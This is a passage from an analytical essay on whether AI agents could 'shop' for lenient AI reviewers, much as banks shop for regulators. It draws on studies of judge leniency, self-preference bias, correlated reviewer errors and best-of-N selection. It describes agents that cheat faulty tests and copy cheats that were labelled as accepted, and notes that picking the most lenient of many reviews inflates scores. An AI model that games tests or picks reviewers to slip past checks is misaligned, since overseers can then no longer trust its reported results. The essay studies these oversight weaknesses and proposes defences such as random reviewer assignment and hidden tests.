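| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67% ($0.044) | 47% ($0.095) | 45% ($0.120) |

The cheapest reviewer was also the most lenient, so an agent that was only trying to save money would choose it. Nobody could tell from the choice alone whether the agent wanted a low price or an easy verdict. The same ambiguity arises when a bank says it changed charters to reduce compliance costs.

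Some of the 55 "wrong" changes may have been acceptable, because for 32 of them the stronger test may have checked for something the task didn't require. That makes it harder to say which reviewer was right, but the reviewers still reached different verdicts on the same code, and that difference is enough to make shopping possible.

AI judges can differ in how leniently they score the same work. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), three agents graded the same 117 AI-written papers on a ten-point scale. The most lenient agent's scores were 2.8 points above the strictest one's, mostly because it scored every paper higher, not just its own. In *ShoppingComp* (2025), a test of AI shopping assistants, one judge gave GPT-5's answers about 37 percent and two others gave them about 49 percent. All three judges ranked the assistants in the same order, so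 the choice of judge affected only the absolute scores. A more lenient judge would therefore help an agent pass a fixed threshold but not win first place.

Some AI reviewers are strict. The six code reviewers in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) accepted only about 1 percent of wrong programs, and rejected 10.6 percent of correct ones when asked for a simple verdict. The changes that Shen and colleagues used were probably harder to judge, because most had already passed one set of tests. When reviewers are this strict, a second opinion will often correct a mistake, and a ban on resubmitting work would prevent those corrections.

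### Do models go easy on their own work?

An agent that can review its own work may not need to search for a lenient reviewer. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had ten models rate computer code and other actions for safety or correctness. The models gave higher ratings to work they had just produced than to the same work presented in a new conversation. In one setting, this made a model five times as likely to approve code influenced by malicious instructions. Telling a model that it had written something had little effect, so the bias seems to come from continuing the same conversation. Starting a new conversation for each review should remove much of it.

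Models may also favor answers from their own model family. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, had models from four families compare pairs of answers. A family's answers got between 3.4 and 8.4 percentage points more support from a judge in that family than from the other judges. The judges all compared the same answers, so a family could not appear biased just because it wrote better ones. But the order of the answers mattered much more. Swapping the two answers changed the judge's pick in 55 percent of cases.

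More capable models aren't necessarily fairer judges. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on pairs of answers of roughly equal quality. The more capable models often favored their own answers as much as the less capable ones did, or more. However, *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) found no favoritism towards a judge's own model family large enough to inflate its results.

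### What happens when attempts are cheap?

A bond seller might ask three agencies for a rating, but an AI agent could ask for a hundred reviews, which would cost between 23 cents and $12 at the prices in the table above.

The earlier calculation for bond ratings applies here too. If a typical error is again one point, the highest of ten independent scores overstates the quality of the work by about 1.5 points on average, and the highest of a hundred by about 2.5. The bias grows more slowly with each extra review, so most of it comes from the first few.

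This assumes that the reviewers' errors are independent, but in practice they aren't. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten AI judges, which provided only as much information as about 3.5 independent ones. Three leading models from different companies were more accurate, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56.

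The part of an error that all reviewers share moves every score in the same direction, so an agent can't gain from it by choosing among reviewers. If the correlation between reviewers' errors is ρ, the expected bias from picking the best score is √(1 − ρ) times what it would be with independent reviewers. The table applies this formula to the two correlations. It is only a rough illustration because Hossain and colleagues measured right and wrong verdicts rather than scores.

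| Reviews, best one reported | Independent errors | Correlation 0.21 | Correlation 0.56 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 2.2 | 1.7 |

Shared blind spots therefore make shopping less rewarding, but they also make honest checking less useful. If every reviewer misses the same kind of bug, it will get through even without shopping. This problem may be getting worse, because *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' errors become more similar as the models become more capable. Using reviewers from different model families lowers the correlation between errors but doesn't remove the blind spot, according to *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026).

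Repeated reviews by the same model are probably even less independent. When Shen and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 review 20 of the changes again, it reached the same verdict on each one as before. With so few repeats, the true rate of changed verdicts could still be as high as 16 percent. Even so, an agent would probably gain much less from resubmitting identical work to the same reviewer than the calculation for independent errors suggests.

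Resubmitting different work is more complicated, because some versions are better than others. Suppose an agent writes ten versions whose quality varies as much as the reviewer's errors do. The version with the best score will score about 2.2 points above average, but only half of that will be real improvement. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) found that a moderately accurate judge, choosing among four answers, achieved only 21 percent of the improvement over a random choice that a perfect judge would have achieved. Trying several versions is sensible, as long as nobody treats the winning score as an unbiased measure of quality.

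### One lenient verdict can spread

Vaid found that when one agent's cheat is accepted, it can change how other agents behave. Vaid gave agents programming problems that each included a faulty test, which correct code would fail. Vaid told the agents not to write code just to pass a test, and let them report the problem instead. Most of the experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, and only 7 percent of its agents cheated when they worked alone.

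In one experiment, teams of agents shared a record of each other's code, and an automatic check labeled code as accepted if it passed the tests. Of the agents who saw a teammate's cheat labeled as accepted, 94 percent cheated too, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work. The label itself made a difference, since in another experiment, adding a line that said an audit had reversed the acceptance cut cheating from 96 to 68 percent.

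Replacing the automatic check with an AI reviewer helped, but it didn't stop the cheating. The reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw one of those cheats also cheated. Vaid suggests that agents treat acceptance as permission. But they can also learn how to pass the test from a visible cheat, which would explain why some agents copied cheats that the reviewer had rejected.

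Models differed widely. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments and used only programming problems, so we can't tell from the results how often this happens in ordinary use.

These experiments suggest that a lenient reviewer could do harm beyond its own mistakes, because other AI agents may imitate what it approves. They aren't evidence of shopping, since the agents couldn't choose their reviewer. If a shared record also named the reviewer, agents might learn which one to use, but nobody seems to have tested this.

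Agents might also all move to a lenient reviewer at once, whereas few banks change regulator in any one year. If one agent had a reason to prefer a lenient reviewer, many others built on the same model would probably share that preference. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), 18 of 30 agents built on the same model gave their separate copies of a project the same name.

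### How far does the comparison with banks hold?

The conditions for shopping can hold for AI agents. Reviewers differ in leniency, an agent may need an approval to finish its task, and switching reviewers takes seconds rather than the weeks a bank needs. A new reviewer may also know nothing about earlier rejections, much as the OCC lacked part of Vineyard Bank's history.

Catering is less likely with an AI model, because it earns no fees and has no budget to protect, but its developer may earn money each time someone uses it. If agents tended to settle on reviewers that approved their work, lenient models would get more business, and their developers would have a reason to keep them lenient. This is an inference, since there is no evidence that any developer has done it. A company that wants its bugs found would also have good reason to avoid a lenient reviewer. The risk is greater when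 the approval is meant to satisfy someone else, such as a customer or a regulator, because the company might then benefit from leniency, as some insurers do from inflated bond ratings.

The biggest practical difference is that a company can easily stop its agents from choosing their reviewers. Gujarat needed a major reform to assign reviewers to factories at random, but a company may only need to change its software settings. Repeat checks are cheap too. If a review costs 12 cents, having a second model repeat one in five would add about 2.4 cents to the average cost of checking a change. The company can also record every verdict, so that people can distinguish an approval after nine rejections from one at the first attempt.

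None of this would catch an error that all the reviewers share. A company needs a different kind of check for that, such as a person who inspects a sample of the work. Vaid also recommends labeling code as accepted only after it passes tests that the agents can't see.
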